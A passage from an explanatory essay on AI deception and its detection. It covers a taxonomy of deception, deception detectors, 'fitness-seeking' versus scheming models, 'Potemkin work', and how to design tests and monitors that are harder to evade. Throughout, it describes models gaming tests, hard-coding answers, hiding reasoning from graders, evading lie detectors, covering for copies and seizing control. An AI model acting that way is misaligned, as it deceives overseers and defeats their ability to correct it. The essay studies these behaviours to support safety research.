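| Passive: the misleading signal is always there | A stick insect; the robot hand | Measuring the hidden fact directly |
| Conditioned: a situation triggers it | An opossum playing dead; a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice | Changing the trigger and comparing the behaviour |
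| Complex: the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player who bluffs | Changing what the deceiver believes about its target |

A conditioned response is often hard to tell from complex deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than an attempt to change the owner's mind. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing its prompt to vary what it believes.

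Smith and colleagues want detectors mainly for complex deception, because they think developers already have other tools for the rest. Flattery, for example, can do harm, but developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train the model to do it less. A model that understands its situation might try to defeat those efforts. This is a good reason to think mindless concealment is easier to correct, if developers know what to measure.

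A detector could work perfectly on strategic deception and still miss reflexive concealment, because the two may have little in common inside the network. Researchers can't yet establish how well detectors work even on strategic deception, because they lack examples they can confidently label. *Hoodwinked*, for example, assigned one player the role of killer, so that player's lies may show only that the model was playing its part. Prompts can also appear to change what a model believes, in which case a false answer may be sincere.

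*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Calling a system deceptive describes its beliefs and aims, but researchers who study a network's internals find the steps of a computation. The two sometimes correspond closely. For example, some models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that reliably makes them refuse a request. But a chess program that searches through possible moves may contain the knowledge that one move is better than another without storing it in any single part. Deception could be spread through a computation in the same way, as in Soares's story.

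The post suggests looking for abilities that strategic deception probably needs, such as modelling oneself, modelling other people's beliefs, pursuing long-term goals and hiding one's reasoning. Each of these may be easier to identify on its own. Ofria's programs had none of these abilities, so an inspector who looked only for them would have cleared every program.

Anthropic thinks a reliable lie detector would make hiding harder, but points out another gap in what it can catch. It scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. The Lausanne robots, for example, concealed food by switching off their lights when they were at it, without asserting anything.

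### Why fitness-seekers are safer than schemers

Between mindless concealment and scheming lie Mallen's fitness-seekers, which aim only to do well in training and evaluation. In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, he gives three reasons to consider them safer than schemers:

- They are often cheap to satisfy. A model that wants a high reward on its current task doesn't need to control the world, and developers can simply give it the reward.
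- Different copies don't share a goal. A reward-seeker that monitors another copy of itself gains nothing by covering up for it, and would happily report it for a reward.
- They are likely to misbehave visibly at first. A model that cares only about the current task can't wait years for a better opportunity, and may not care whether anyone catches it afterwards.

Mallen is less worried about simple habits, such as hard-coding the expected answer to a faulty software test. In his earlier post on fitness-seekers, he suspects that such habits are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and produce coherent behaviour only in familiar circumstances. A mindless response to a cue is one such habit. It could do serious harm if the model had an important job, but the model would not be working towards that harm or trying to get round obstacles.

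Even so, fitness-seekers could lead to disaster in several ways. The most immediate is what Mallen calls "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever somebody might check it and is poor elsewhere. He thinks this would hurt safety research more than work on making AI more capable, because developers can see whether a new model performs better but can't easily see whether a safety argument is sound. They might then go ahead with false confidence. This can happen even if a model doesn't think about its graders, since training that rewards only the visible parts of a task can make neglecting the rest a habit.

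Other dangers do require more thought from the AI. A fitness-seeker with a very ambitious task might adopt a long-term goal and spread it to other copies through shared memory. Because fitness-seekers are easy to satisfy, an outsider could also win them over by promising reward. A sufficiently capable one might take control from humans because that is the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward. Mallen therefore regards fitness-seeking as easier to handle in the near future, but not as safe in much more powerful AI.

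His proposed precautions depend on what these models want. Developers could give a fitness-seeker most of the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, so that it has less to gain from subversion. They could also use copies of a model to monitor one another. Neither precaution would prevent a mindless response to a cue, because no want drives it, though a monitor might catch the response if it could recognise the resulting behaviour as harmful.

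### How to design tests that are harder to evade

Ofria's fixed inputs show why developers should vary anything that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, although this helps less against a schemer. They also need to vary features that seem irrelevant, since a network may respond to a file name or writing style that nobody thought of as a signal.

What developers do with the results also matters. If they retrain a model every time it fails, the test becomes part of the selection process. Suppose that out of 100 new models, 80 are sound, 18 have a flaw that the test reveals, and 2 have a flaw that it misses. If developers discard the models that fail, 2 of the remaining 82, or 2.4%, are flawed. Now suppose they retrain the 18 until they pass, and each round of retraining is as likely to hide the flaw as to remove it. On average, 9 of the 18 end up sound and 9 have a hidden flaw, so 11 of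 the 100 models that pass are flawed.

For this reason, Mallen suggests holding some high-quality checks out of training and using them only to evaluate the finished model. He also proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated system. They then see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should take it. If developers train against the result, the model may learn not to believe such offers, or training may produce a more patient model that would rather stay in use than collect the reward. But if they don't, they may keep finding the same misalignment, and competition may tempt them to release the model anyway.

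A detector used in training raises the same problem. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a lie detector helped label which answer in each pair was better, and a model then learned from those labels. When the detector caught most lies, the model became overwhelmingly honest. Otherwise, the model's honesty depended on the details of the training.

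A detector's average catch rate may not be enough to predict how well it will work after a model is trained against it. Suppose that a model tells ten kinds of lie equally often, and that the detector catches 99% of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. It catches 90% overall. Of the lies that get through, 91% are of the tenth kind, so training will mostly reward that kind. If the model comes to tell only that kind, the same detector will catch 10% of its lies. This can happen without the model knowing that the detector exists.

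Developers face a similar choice about whether to grade a model's written reasoning. If graders penalise incriminating thoughts, they may teach a model to stop writing them down. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, which removes this direct pressure. Rewards for the final answer could still make the reasoning less readable, because they change the same network that writes it.

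Apollo Research recommends testing the finished model and also studying how it developed, including its training data, training procedure and saved checkpoints. Studying its development could help detect mindless concealment, because a response to a cue may be weaker or less selective in an earlier checkpoint.

### Why Ofria's last repair is hard to copy

Ofria's last repair succeeded because it left the organisms no environment where fast copying was an advantage. This corresponds to the first of three options that Soares sets out in *Truth and Advantage* for making an AI non-deceptive: make deception useless to it, keep it from noticing that deception is useful, or prevent it from acting on what it notices. Soares calls the first as hard as the whole problem of alignment. The second is difficult because truths are connected, so an AI that reasons well about everything else may work out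 the one fact its developers want it to miss.

Ofria could manage the first because his aim was simple. He could measure copying rates exactly in Avida, and deleting a program did no harm. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI is serving people well. Jozdien adds that developers who plan to shut an AI down when they notice danger may notice it too late, and that they can't work out the long-term consequences of every action.

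The danger therefore depends heavily on how much harm each missed act does. Suppose that monitoring catches each harmful act with probability d, and that developers stop the system at the first one they catch. On average, (1 − d)/d harmful acts go undetected before the system is stopped. That is about 0.11 acts if d is 90%, and only nine even if d is 10%. Nine fast copiers would hardly have mattered in Avida, and nine wrongly refused refunds are easy to put right. But if a single act could do irreversible harm, the relevant figure is the chance of missing the first one, which is still 10% when monitoring catches 90%.

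Developers can reduce that risk by checking actions before they take effect. This works for a payment or a code change, where a reviewer can see most of what will happen, but less well for a long research plan whose faults may not appear for years.

Jozdien would prefer to give a model the goal of not deceiving people, instead of only penalising deceptive thoughts. The model could then use its own abilities to notice when its behaviour misleads someone by accident. Jozdien expects this to be very difficult, since developers would have to identify a model's goals inside the network and steer them reliably. It would also help only with models that can understand the consequences of their actions. Ofria's programs could not have adopted such a goal, so the only remedy for systems that simple is to change what selection rewards.
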